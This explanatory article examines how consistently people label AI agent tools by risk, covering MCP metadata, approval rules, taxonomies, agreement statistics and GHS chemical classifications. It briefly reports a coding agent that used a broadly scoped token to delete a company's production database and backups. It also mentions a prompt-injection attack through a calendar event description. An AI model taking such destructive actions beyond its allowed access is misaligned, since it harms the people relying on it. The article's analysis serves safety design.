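# How consistently can people classify AI agent tools by risk

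## What it means to classify an agent's tools by risk

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task for a person and decides what to do next. The model itself can only produce text. The agent does everything else through tools, which are functions it can call to read from or act on something outside the model, such as a calendar, a disk, a mail server or a bank account. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists tools as one of the three components of an agent, along with the model and its instructions. An agent that can only draft a letter and one that can also send it may run on the same model and differ only in their tools.

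Many schemes for keeping agents safe sort tools into risk classes and treat each class differently. These schemes assume that two people who apply the same rules to the same tool will put it in the same class. Researchers can test this assumption, which is about people as much as software.

### Tools, tool calls and metadata

A tool call is one use of a tool with particular inputs. The model names the tool and supplies the inputs, and the software around the model runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses the running example of `get_weather`, a tool whose only input is a location. A call with "New York" returns a temperature and the words "partly cloudy".

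The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard by which servers offer tools to agents. An MCP server is a small program that packages one or more tools. When an application requests a server's list of tools, it receives metadata for each one: a name, a description in ordinary language, and a format for the inputs it accepts. The tool's developer writes this metadata. It matters for classification because it is often all that a rater (a person or model that assigns a class) sees of the tool.

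Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 agent tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. From download figures, he estimated that tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of tool use over that period. The rest look things up or help the model reason.

An assistant in an ordinary office might have the five tools below. The names are invented, but the kinds are common.

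| Tool | What it does | One possible call |
|---|---|---|
| `read_calendar` | Returns the events in a person's calendar | Fetch the finance director's events for next week |
| `write_file` | Creates a file or overwrites an existing one | Save the minutes of a meeting |
| `send_email` | Sends a message to any address | Send the minutes to a client |
| `delete_table` | Removes a table and everything in it from a database | Delete a table of test orders |
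| `run_shell` | Runs any command on the computer's command line | List the files in a folder |

### What the labels are for

A label is the class that a rater assigns to a tool, and in practice it determines how the tool is supervised. Some tools run freely, some need a person's approval, and some are withheld from the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, implements these outcomes as "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules. A deny rule that names a whole tool hides it from the model. Docker's agent software uses the same three categories, and its sample configuration allows every tool whose name begins with `read_`, so a tool called `read_calendar` would run without approval because of its name alone.

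Developers usually classify a tool's risk first, then apply a rule based on that class. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool low, medium or high, according to whether it can write, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The rating then triggers an automatic response, such as a pause for further checks or a referral to a human. On the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the maintainers of MCP describe a similar use, in which an application might skip the confirmation dialog for a tool that its developer has marked read-only and show a warning before a destructive one runs. They also report that people who build autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction. Rating a tool's risk too high therefore causes problems too, because people have to review calls that didn't need their attention.

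People can read a risk rubric correctly and still disagree about a tool's level. Suppose two teams in one company label `read_calendar` using the five-level rubric from *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), a study of how agents find tools. L1 is for read-only tools with no side effects. L2 covers minor reversible actions and access to personal data that is not sensitive, L3 covers sensitive data and lasting changes, L4 covers irreversible actions and system-level permissions, and L5 covers large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy. The first team chooses L1 because the tool changes nothing. The second team chooses L3 because calendars can contain sensitive data, such as medical appointments, job interviews or a meeting with a company that the firm hopes to buy.

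If company policy lets L1 and L2 tools run freely and requires approval from L3 upwards, the first team's agents can read everyone's calendar unattended, while the second team's agents have to stop and ask. A shared list of labels makes this worse, because whichever team labels the tool first sets the level of protection for both. If the entry just says "L1", the other team can't tell whether anyone considered privacy and dismissed it or never thought about it.

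In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), a language model drafted labels sorting 3,264 tools into "read", "write" and "administer", and an author audited a sample. An independent rater then labelled 150 of the tools without seeing the existing labels, and disagreed on 27. For 20 of those, the existing label was "write" and the rater chose "administer". Careless errors would probably have been more scattered, so the two sets of labels seem to reflect different ideas of where administering begins. A tool like `delete_table` could fall on either side. If a policy required approval only for "administer" tools, those 20 tools would run unattended under the existing labels but wait for a person under the rater's.

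### Seven ways to build a taxonomy

Both of those schemes are taxonomies, meaning sets of classes with rules for assigning items to them, and they cut up the same ground differently. There are more options than these two. In January 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held a workshop on agent tools with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, reports that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive taxonomy, and sets out seven approaches that the participants identified. Applied to `send_email`, they produce very different kinds of answer:

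- **Function:** what action does the tool enable? It sends a message.
- **Access:** can the tool reach external resources, and can it write? It can do both.
- **Risk:** how severe is the possible harm, do the effects linger, and can anyone reverse them? An email can carry confidential data to a stranger, and the sender cannot count on getting it back.
- **Reliability:** does the tool work dependably, and can a given model use it dependably? That depends partly on how often the model picks the wrong address. (This is a different sense of "reliability" from the statistical one defined further on.)
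- **Modality:** does the tool work through plain text, robotics commands or some other form? Plain text.
- **Monitoring:** how well can people observe the effects? A mail log shows that a message left, and little about what happened next.
- **Autonomy:** how much discretion does the agent have to use the tool without a user stepping in? That depends on how someone has set up the agent.

A rater can learn the function of `send_email` from its description, but not the degree of autonomy. NIST notes that some approaches consider factors beyond the tool itself, and that a risk-based taxonomy in particular "will depend on deployment conditions". The participants did not settle on one approach, but some suggested that combining several would be a promising direction for future work.

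NIST then sets out two taxonomies in full. The first sorts tools by function into three groups. Perception tools let a model observe its environment, such as through a database or an internet search. Reasoning tools help it plan, analyse or manage its memory. Action tools affect the environment directly, and NIST divides them into seven types: authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions, physical extensions such as robot arms, interaction with humans, and interaction with other agents. Of the five office tools, `run_shell` fits easily under running code, and so does `write_file`, since NIST lists file operations there. `read_calendar` is harder to place. It fits the definition of a perception tool because it lets the model observe something, but NIST gives "calendar" as an example of a software extension, which is a type of action tool. A rater who follows the definition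 will disagree with one who follows the example, even though this taxonomy doesn't involve judging danger at all.

The second taxonomy sorts tools by what they may do (read only, write within constraints, or write freely) and where they do it (in a trusted or an untrusted environment). NIST's examples of the six combinations are whole agent systems instead of single tools. For read-only access, the trusted example is looking up documents in a trusted store before answering, and the untrusted one is a "deep research" agent that browses the web. For constrained writing, the trusted example is using one application through its own interface, and the untrusted one is using a web browser. For free write access, the trusted example is a coding agent in a trusted repository, and the untrusted one is a general computer-use agent. The calendar tool is clearly read-only, but it is much less clear whether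 a calendar is a trusted environment, because outsiders can send invitations. The MCP maintainers mention an attack that researchers demonstrated using a malicious description in a Google Calendar event.

Neither of the worked taxonomies ranks tools by danger. NIST suggests people could use the second to develop a risk taxonomy if they added finer levels of permission and trust and knew the particular deployment.

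### Describing a tool and judging it

Whether a tool can change anything is a question of fact, though sometimes a hard one to settle, while how dangerous it is depends on a judgement about which harms matter and how much. Stein, who used NIST's categories to sort his 177,436 tools, assesses the two separately. He first classifies each tool as perception, reasoning or action. He then estimates the stakes from a US Department of Labor survey in which workers reported how much their decisions affect other people, money and reputation. Tools for submitting feedback and for submitting cryptocurrency trades are both action tools, but the trading tool is far more consequential. An obvious weakness is that the score describes the occupation a tool supports, and only indirectly the tool itself. Still, readers who disagree about the stakes can use the factual classification.

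Most practical schemes mix plain descriptions of a tool with judgments of degree. OpenAI's four factors include both a description (can the tool write?) and a matter of degree (how much money is involved?), and the developer has to combine them into a one-word rating with no stated weights. Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, which the university applies to whole AI systems, puts a system in the low tier if it meets "any" of several conditions, one of which is that it can only perform read-only actions. Systems that handle health records go in the high tier. Read literally, these rules place an assistant that only looks up patients' records in both tiers. A sensible rater would presumably pick the higher one, but the written rules don't say to do so.

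### Hazard and risk

Regulators of chemicals have long separated two ideas that the phrase "risk label" blurs. A hazard is the capacity of a thing to cause harm, whatever its use. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in given circumstances. The United Nations (2024) builds its Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) on this distinction: the capacity to harm depends on a chemical's intrinsic properties, and risk enters only with exposure. The GHS text gives a simple formula,

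hazard × exposure = risk,

so that reducing either factor reduces the risk. The GHS classifies hazards. It leaves the assessment of risk to the authorities in each country.

A deletion in April 2026 shows why the difference between hazard and exposure matters for agents. A coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took a single call and that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to the founder's account in the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, which is a copy for testing, when it found an access token that gave it authority over everything the company kept with its cloud provider. The same deletion, aimed at a scratch copy with a token that reached nothing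 else, would have been routine because the exposure would have been lower, even though the hazard was the same.

A rater who has only the metadata of `delete_table` can therefore identify a hazard, that the tool can destroy data, but cannot know whether the table matters, whether a backup exists or what the agent's credentials reach. When a public catalogue marks such a tool "high risk", it is labelling the tool's hazard rather than its risk. Even a hazard label fits `run_shell` poorly, because its danger varies from one call to the next. For example, Claude Code lists the files in a folder without asking, but in its ordinary manual mode it asks before running a project's tests, even though both actions use the same shell tool.

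### Agreement and correctness

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent ratings of the same item give the same label. Researchers usually report it with coefficients such as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which correct for chance agreement. Validity is the degree to which a label is correct. If a tool has one correct label, and one rater assigns it L1 while another assigns it L3, at least one of them is wrong, so poor reliability limits validity. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because raters can make the same mistake.

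An agent tool's metadata can misdescribe what the tool does. The MCP maintainers point out that a server can mark a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, and the specification requires applications to distrust such markings unless they trust the server. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), three people independently labelled 120 tools and agreed closely. They saw only each tool's name, description and input format, and they neither ran the tools nor read the code. The researchers say that the labels record what the metadata indicates. If a developer had described a tool wrongly, all three raters could have agreed on the wrong label, and the agreement statistic would have been just as high.

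Evidence about whether raters agree does not settle whether their labels are correct, or whether one fixed label per tool can be correct at all.

The first question is the easiest to study, but MCP dates only from November 2024 and the record for agent tools is short. Chemical and workplace hazards make a useful comparison because trained people have classified them under written rules for decades, and researchers have measured how well those people agree. The rules for chemicals also changed during that time. UNITAR's *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024) notes that before the GHS, which a United Nations sub-committee adopted in December 2002, a product could count as flammable or toxic in one country but not in another.

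## How agreement between raters is measured

To compare chemical hazard lists with labels on agent tools, researchers need a measure of agreement that works for both. The simplest is exact agreement, the share of items to which the raters gave the same label. For the 150 relabelled tools described earlier, exact agreement was 82%. That figure is hard to interpret because two people who labelled the tools without looking at them would also agree on many.

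### Agreement by chance

Two raters who label tools "low" or "high" risk at random will still agree on some of them. If each labels half the tools high, both will say "high" for about a quarter of the tools and "low" for another quarter, so they will agree on about half. Chance agreement rises when one label is more common. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) shows that two raters who independently put 70% of items in the same class will agree on 58% of them. If they put 90% there, they will agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 for the common label, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for the rare one). Raters can therefore reach 82% exact agreement whether they classify tools carefully or at random.

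Percent agreement also has a minimum. If two raters each label 10 of 100 tools high risk and the rest not high risk, they disagree most when they pick entirely different tools. That produces 20 disagreements, so they still agree on 80% of the tools.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for chance in 1960, and Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, review the many extensions that followed. His coefficient is

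kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is the agreement the raters would reach if each kept their own overall share of "low" and "high" labels but assigned them independently of the other. Kappa is the amount by which their actual agreement exceeds expected agreement, divided by the most it could have exceeded it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything lower.

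In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, researchers asked 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren whether they had ever smoked a cigarette, once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. The two answers matched for 86 children, or 91.5%. Since 63 children said yes on the questionnaire and 67 in the interview, unrelated answers would have matched about 57% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.915 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572), or 0.80.

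In an invented example, two raters label each of two catalogues of 100 tools. Nearly all the tools in the lopsided catalogue are low risk, while half of those in the balanced catalogue are high risk. In each catalogue, the raters disagree on eight tools, and each rater labels four of those eight "high".

| | Lopsided catalogue | Balanced catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say low | 90 | 46 |
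| Both raters say high | 2 | 46 |
| Raters disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Exact agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Expected agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the lopsided catalogue, each rater calls 94 tools low and 6 high, so expected agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. In the balanced catalogue, each rater calls 50 tools low and 50 high, so expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.42 / 0.5, or 0.84. Kappa makes agreement look poor in the first catalogue and excellent in the second, although the raters agree on 92% of tools in both.

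### The prevalence problem

When one class is rare, kappa can be low even though the raters agree on almost everything. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem. It matters for agent tools because most are harmless, so a realistic catalogue looks more like the lopsided one. Doctors often look for rare conditions, and according to *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, clinicians and researchers have long been unhappy with kappa because it can be low when agreement is high.

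The effect can occur even if the raters' accuracy stays the same. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives a formula for kappa from how accurate the raters are and how common the trait is. The table applies his formula to two raters who each label 95% of dangerous tools and 95% of harmless tools correctly, and who make their mistakes independently.

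| Share of tools that are truly high risk | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | How often the second rater confirms a "high" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 19% |

The last column suggests that the fall in kappa reflects a real difference between the rows. When dangerous tools are rare, most of the "high" labels are false alarms about harmless tools, and the second rater rarely makes the same false alarm. Someone who relied on these raters to find the dangerous tools would have good reason to be disappointed in the bottom row. Gwet regards the fall as a defect in kappa, since the raters are equally accurate in every row. But I think kappa describes a set of raters working on a particular collection, so kappas from catalogues with different mixes of tools aren't directly comparable.

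Kappa is also unstable when one class is rare. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that its standard errors are typically large when the classes are very uneven in size. In the lopsided catalogue, if one rater changes a single disputed label from low to high, so that both raters now say high, kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.42. The same change in the balanced catalogue raises it from 0.84 to 0.86.

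### Gwet's AC1, for and against

Gwet proposed a replacement called AC1. In his example, two raters check 125 people for a trait. Both find it in 118 people, and they disagree about the other seven. Exact agreement is 94%, but a close relative of kappa is −0.03, which would mean the raters agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. Gwet finds this absurd and attributes it to the way such coefficients estimate chance agreement.

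Kappa's version of chance has both raters handing out all their labels independently. Gwet assumes instead that raters guess only some of the time. A rater who knows where an item belongs labels it correctly, and a rater who doesn't know flips a fair coin. If at least one of the two is guessing, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from the spread of the labels, treating an even split as a sign of much guessing and a lopsided one as a sign of little. This gives

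chance agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p),

where p is the average share of items that the raters put in one of the two classes. The rest of the formula is the same as for kappa. In the lopsided catalogue p is 0.06, chance agreement is 0.113, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or 0.91. In the balanced catalogue chance agreement is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa.

AC1 is attractive because it is stable. For the raters who are 95% accurate, it stays between 0.81 and 0.89 in all three rows of the table above. Clinical data show the same tendency. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a 2013 study that Gwet co-wrote, looked at four pairs of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder. The pairs agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, with kappa ranging from 0.57 to 1.00 and AC1 from 0.76 to 1.00. The two coefficients also ranked two of the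 pairs differently. One pair had a higher kappa than the other (0.74 against 0.60) but a lower AC1 (0.82 against 0.84).

Vach and Gerke object to the formula itself. If two raters label independently and use each class equally often, 2 × p × (1 − p) is the probability that they *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which Vach and Gerke find counterintuitive. So for a fixed rate of agreement, AC1 rises as one class gets rarer, even though high agreement becomes easier to reach by chance.

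AC1 can be high even when raters choose at random. If the two raters of the lopsided catalogue had each picked six tools at random and rated them high, they would have agreed on 88.7% of the tools on average. That gives an AC1 of 0.87, only slightly below the 0.91 of the raters who assessed the tools. Vach and Gerke also work out a worse case, in which two raters each put 90% of items in one class and never agree on an item in the other. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. This would happen if two safety teams each flagged ten tools out of the same hundred and had none in common.

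The raters did not agree that the trait was absent in any of Gwet's 125 people. If "absent" had meant "dangerous", they would not have agreed on any dangerous items.

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* takes a position in between. It accepts Gwet's assumption that raters guess occasionally as more realistic than Cohen's, but finds Gwet's formula biased. Under Gwet's assumption, raters disagree on half of the hard cases, so a disagreement rate of 8% implies that 16% of cases are hard and that raters agree by luck on 8% of all cases. Putting those numbers into the usual formula gives 0.91 for both invented catalogues, whereas AC1 gives 0.84 for the balanced one.

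Many disputes about tools probably don't come from guessing. The two teams that gave `read_calendar` different levels in the earlier example weren't guessing, and each would likely give the same answer again. AC1 can still be a useful second figure where a class is rare, as long as the reader also sees kappa and the counts behind both.

### Ordered levels and weighted kappa

So far every disagreement has counted the same. On a five-level scale that seems too harsh, since L1 against L2 is a smaller quarrel than L1 against L5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, allowed for this by giving partial credit to near misses. A researcher assigns a cost to each size of disagreement, and then

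weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed cost / average cost expected by chance).

With linear weights, the penalty for a disagreement is proportional to the number of levels between the two labels. Quadratic weights use the square of that number, so on a five-level scale the penalty is 1 for labels four levels apart, 9/16 for three, 4/16 for two and 1/16 for one.

The choice of weights can change kappa a lot. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed the judgements of two neurologists who had reviewed the records of 149 patients. Each sorted the patients into four classes: certain, probable, possible, and doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for only 64 patients, or 43%. From the published counts, ordinary kappa is 0.21, while weighted kappa is 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52 with quadratic weights. Quadratic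 weights raise kappa so much because 64 of the 85 disagreements were only one class apart. A reader who sees "weighted kappa 0.52" without being told the weights can't know how often the neurologists gave the same diagnosis.

Tool risk levels often trigger different treatment, so some disagreements matter more than others. If approval starts at L3, as in the company policy described earlier, a dispute between L2 and L3 affects whether a person sees the call, while a dispute between L4 and L5 does not. Quadratic weights still count each as a sixteenth of the largest possible disagreement. Weights that follow the policy would be more informative. Landis and Koch did something similar for the neurologists by merging certain with probable and possible with doubtful. With these two classes, the neurologists agreed on 111 of the 149 patients, and kappa is 0.41. A company could likewise merge the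 levels on each side of its approval line and report the result next to the five-level figure.

### Several raters, missing labels and multiple labels

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to larger groups in 1971, and Gwet sets out the calculation. Each tool's score is the number of pairs of raters who gave it the same label, divided by the number of possible pairs. If three raters label a tool low, low and high, one of the three pairs agrees, so the tool scores a third. The observed agreement is the average score over all tools. The expected agreement is calculated by pooling the labels of all raters, squaring the share of labels in each class, and adding up the squares.

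If a third rater classified the lopsided catalogue, all three might choose low for 90 tools and high for two, and split on the other eight, with one choosing high and two choosing low. They would be unanimous on 92% of the tools, but average agreement between pairs of raters would be 94.7%, and Fleiss' kappa would be 0.40. With more than two raters, "92% agreement" could mean either unanimous or average pairwise agreement, so studies should specify which one they report.

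Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, developed it for content analysis, where trained readers sort texts into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

Because the formula works with disagreement, a researcher can choose how large each kind of disagreement counts as. The software package *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) has built-in distances for measuring this on unordered classes, ordered classes and numerical scales, and users can define their own. Alpha can also be calculated with any number of raters and with missing labels. A rater who knows databases may skip the cloud tools, and dropping every tool with a missing label could throw away much of the data. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure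 for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) proposed alpha as the standard measure for this kind of work, arguing that having so many coefficients leaves researchers confused about which to use.

Alpha also has the prevalence problem. For the two invented catalogues, it is 0.29 and 0.84, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

Krippendorff's alpha can handle tools that carry several labels at once, which ordinary kappa cannot. One rater might mark `send_email` as both "can disclose data" and "hard to reverse", while another marks only "can disclose data". Treating each combination of labels as a separate class would count this as complete disagreement, but a user-defined distance can give partial credit. One simple distance is the number of labels that only one rater used divided by the number that either rater used, which is one half here. Krippendorff's *Measuring the Reliability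 of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* (2004) addresses the underlying problem, that a single item may support more than one interpretation, and the Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers software for a multi-label version called mvn-Alpha.

### What counts as good agreement

Most papers that report a kappa also attach a word to it, and the words usually come from Landis and Koch:

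| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their example of two neurologists. Under the stricter convention usually applied to Krippendorff's alpha, researchers rely on values of 0.80 or more, draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. A result of 0.65 would be "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but discarded under the convention for alpha.

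Neither set of cut-offs is authoritative for tool labels. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. A kappa of 0.65 might be enough for sorting a tool directory that people browse, but it seems too low for a list used to decide which tools can delete data without human approval.

The Landis and Koch labels are also meant for kappa and don't carry over to AC1, which tends to be higher. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters and a senior colleague made 1,170 decisions about which reasons for a catheter applied to which patients. The two raters matched the senior one on 91.2% and 94.0% of decisions, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.71, which the labels class as "substantial" agreement. AC1 for the same decisions was 0.885 and 0.925, which would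 count as "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke advise against using the labels for AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

### Agreement on the dangerous class

Any overall figure combines agreement about harmless and dangerous tools, and the harmless ones usually affect it more. In the lopsided catalogue, each rater called six tools high, and two of those tools were the same. When one rater called a tool high, the other agreed a third of the time, compared with 96% of the time for low. In the balanced catalogue, both figures are 92%.

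If a company requires approval only for high-risk tools, switching from one rater's list to the other's in the lopsided catalogue would remove the requirement from four of the six tools that had it and add it to four others. Readers can't see this from the exact agreement of 92%. The kappa of 0.29 is a sign of a problem, but readers can't tell from it which class the raters disagree about. Reporting agreement separately for each class shows this. With so few high-risk tools, the figure for that class will be rough and should be reported with the counts.

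In the catheter study, one rater matched the senior colleague more often overall and had the higher kappa and AC1. But that rater confirmed 75% of the decisions the senior colleague had endorsed, while the other rater confirmed 82%.

No agreement coefficient shows why raters disagree. The tool description might be vague, a rater might be careless, or two raters might be imagining different uses for the tool. Telling these causes apart requires a study designed to do so.

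### Raters who agree and are wrong

None of these formulas includes the correct answer, so raters can agree and still be wrong. In the Derbyshire data, a child who hid his smoking in both the questionnaire and the interview counts as an agreement and raises kappa just as an honest child does. Raters can also agree because they follow the same bad rule. If a rubric puts every read-only tool in the lowest class, raters will agree more the more carefully they follow it, even though they will give that class to a tool that reads stored passwords.

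If each tool has one correct label, agreement does limit how accurate raters can be on average. In either invented catalogue, exactly one rater is wrong about each of the eight disputed tools, so at least 8 of the 200 labels are wrong and average accuracy can't exceed 96%. But exact agreement alone doesn't rule out much lower accuracy. If both raters were wrong about all 92 tools they agreed on, which is unlikely, average accuracy would be 4%.

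AC1 doesn't correct for confident mistakes that raters share, because Gwet derives it by assuming that a rater who isn't guessing is right. Raters are especially likely to share such mistakes if they had the same training, read the same description, or are copies of one language model. Catching these mistakes takes evidence from outside the ratings, such as reading a tool's code or running it on files that nobody needs.

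## How often official chemical hazard classifications disagree

Governments have had common written criteria for chemical hazards, the GHS, since 2003, and several publish their classifications. Anyone can compare a chemical's classification on the European Union's list with the one on Japan's. Each government is in effect a rater whose labels have legal or commercial consequences. For some hazards, fewer than half of the classifications match.

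### How the GHS sorts chemicals

A "hazard class" in the GHS is a kind of harm. There are 17 classes of physical hazard (such as flammable liquids), ten of health hazard (such as carcinogenicity) and two of environmental hazard. Most classes have numbered categories that rank chemicals, with Category 1 the highest. The category corresponds to a tool's risk level, and one chemical can have categories in many classes.

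Under the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a classifier gathers the relevant data on a chemical, reviews them to identify possible hazards, and compares them with the criteria for each hazard class. The GHS doesn't require new tests, so classifiers depend on existing studies.

For some hazards the comparison is just arithmetic. Acute oral toxicity depends on the LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals:

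| Category | LD50 by mouth (mg per kg of body weight) |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 |

Two classifiers who accept an LD50 of 250 must both choose Category 3, but they can differ over which LD50 to accept. The GHS prefers results from rats but leaves the choice among several valid tests to scientific judgement. *Observations* (Susa-Anderson, 2017), a comparison of published lists for the data company ChemADVISOR, gives the example of dicyclopentadiene, an industrial hydrocarbon. Japan used rat results of 346.5 to 590 and chose Category 4, while New Zealand used a mouse study and chose Category 3.

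The cancer categories have no such cut-offs. They rank substances by how convincing the evidence is that they cause cancer, not by potency. Category 1A is for substances known to cause cancer in people, largely based on human evidence. Category 1B is for substances presumed to do so, largely based on animal evidence, and Category 2 is for suspected carcinogens, where the evidence is weaker.

The classifier considers all the evidence together, which toxicologists call a "weight of evidence" approach. Good human data generally take precedence over other data, but a lack of human cases doesn't necessarily override the findings of a well-run animal study. A single sound positive study may be enough to justify a classification. If a substance causes tumours in animals by a mechanism that clearly doesn't apply to people, the classifier should leave it unclassified. These instructions don't include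 numerical weights, so two toxicologists could follow all of them and still choose different categories.

### Four lists compared

*Classified Chemicals in Accordance with the Globally Harmonized System* (Yazid, Goh and Mokhtar, 2020) compares the mid-2018 lists of the EU, Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand for cancer, germ cell mutagenicity (genetic damage that children can inherit) and reproductive toxicity. It starts from Malaysia's list because that was the shortest, with 229 chemicals, compared with 1,407 for Japan, 4,251 for the EU and about 5,000 for New Zealand.

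| Hazard | All four lists match | Malaysia and EU match | Malaysia and Japan match | Malaysia and New Zealand match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenicity | 54% (77 of 143) | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| Mutagenicity | 66% (96 of 146) | 99% | 75% | 83% |
| Reproductive toxicity | 37% (53 of 145) | 99% | 46% | 73% |

These figures somewhat overstate agreement. Yazid and colleagues compared 147 chemicals, but the totals in the table leave out those for which Malaysia's classification matched none of the others. Formaldehyde, for example, doesn't count as a disagreement, even though Malaysia gave it a different cancer category from the one chosen by the EU, Japan and New Zealand. Including such chemicals lowers the figure for cancer from 54% to 52%. The researchers also merged Categories 1A and 1B, which hid some differences. For four of the chemicals counted as full agreement on cancer, Japan had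 chosen 1A while Malaysia and the EU had chosen 1B.

The biggest problem is that the overall percentage, as with the lopsided catalogue of tools, depends heavily on the harmless class, here the chemicals that none of the four lists calls carcinogens. Of the 77 chemicals on which all four lists agree, 58 are "not classified" for cancer. The lists put the other 19 in the same carcinogen category, and they disagree on 70 more.

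Some of those 58 may not reflect a judgement. The GHS uses "not classified" for a chemical whose data don't meet the criteria and "classification not possible" for one without data. But Yazid and colleagues also kept chemicals that were missing from another country's list, because they assumed that country had not yet classified them. Four blanks could therefore mean that four agencies assessed the chemical and found no hazard, or that some of them never assessed it.

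Malaysia's list probably matches the EU's almost perfectly because Malaysia borrowed from it. Yazid was on the staff of the Malaysian department that keeps the list, and the paper suggests that the department might have drawn on other international lists because it had limited technical resources. If it copied most of its entries from the EU, the 98% and 99% figures don't show whether two agencies working independently would agree, and the four-way comparison is effectively a three-way one between the EU, Japan and New Zealand. Malaysia's match with Japan is more informative because it approximates the EU's match with Japan. It ranges from 46% for reproductive toxicity to 75% for mutagenicity.

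Starting from Malaysia's list also restricts the comparison to at most 229 chemicals, which may not be typical of the thousands on the other lists. A short national list probably favours common industrial chemicals, which researchers are likely to have studied more than most. Agreement on obscure chemicals could be lower because the evidence is thin, or higher because agencies have only one study to use.

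The other three lists are not fully independent either. Yazid and colleagues suspected that several countries had followed the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency. They checked the 77 matching chemicals against IARC's groups and found that the EU and Malaysia agreed with IARC on 86% and Japan on 91%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 46 of the matches are chemicals that don't appear on IARC's list, which the researchers counted as "not classified". Only eight of the EU's 66 matches involve a chemical that both the EU and IARC treat as a possible, probable or known carcinogen.

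### Carcinogens in the EU and Japan

Susa-Anderson compared carcinogen classifications in the EU and Japan. The EU listed 1,247 substances and Japan listed 571, and 240 substances were on both lists. The EU and Japan put 136 of those 240 (57%) in the same category. The EU was stricter on 65 and Japan on 39.

| EU category | Japanese category | Substances |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Japan's | Same as the EU's | 136 |
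| 1B | 2 | 65 |
| 2 | 1B | 30 |
| 1B | 1A | 7 |
| 2 | 1A | 2 |

The last row contains nickel carbonyl and cadmium cyanide, which Japan classifies as known human carcinogens and the EU classifies as only suspected ones. Most of the disagreements, though, are between Categories 1B and 2, which require different warnings on the label. A Category 1B substance has the signal word "Danger" and the statement "May cause cancer", while a Category 2 substance has "Warning" and "Suspected of causing cancer". The category also affects products that contain the substance. A cleaning fluid containing 0.5% of a 1B carcinogen is itself classified as a Category 1 carcinogen, because the limit is 0.1%. If the ingredient is in Category 2, regulators can choose whether to require a cancer warning on the label at that concentration.

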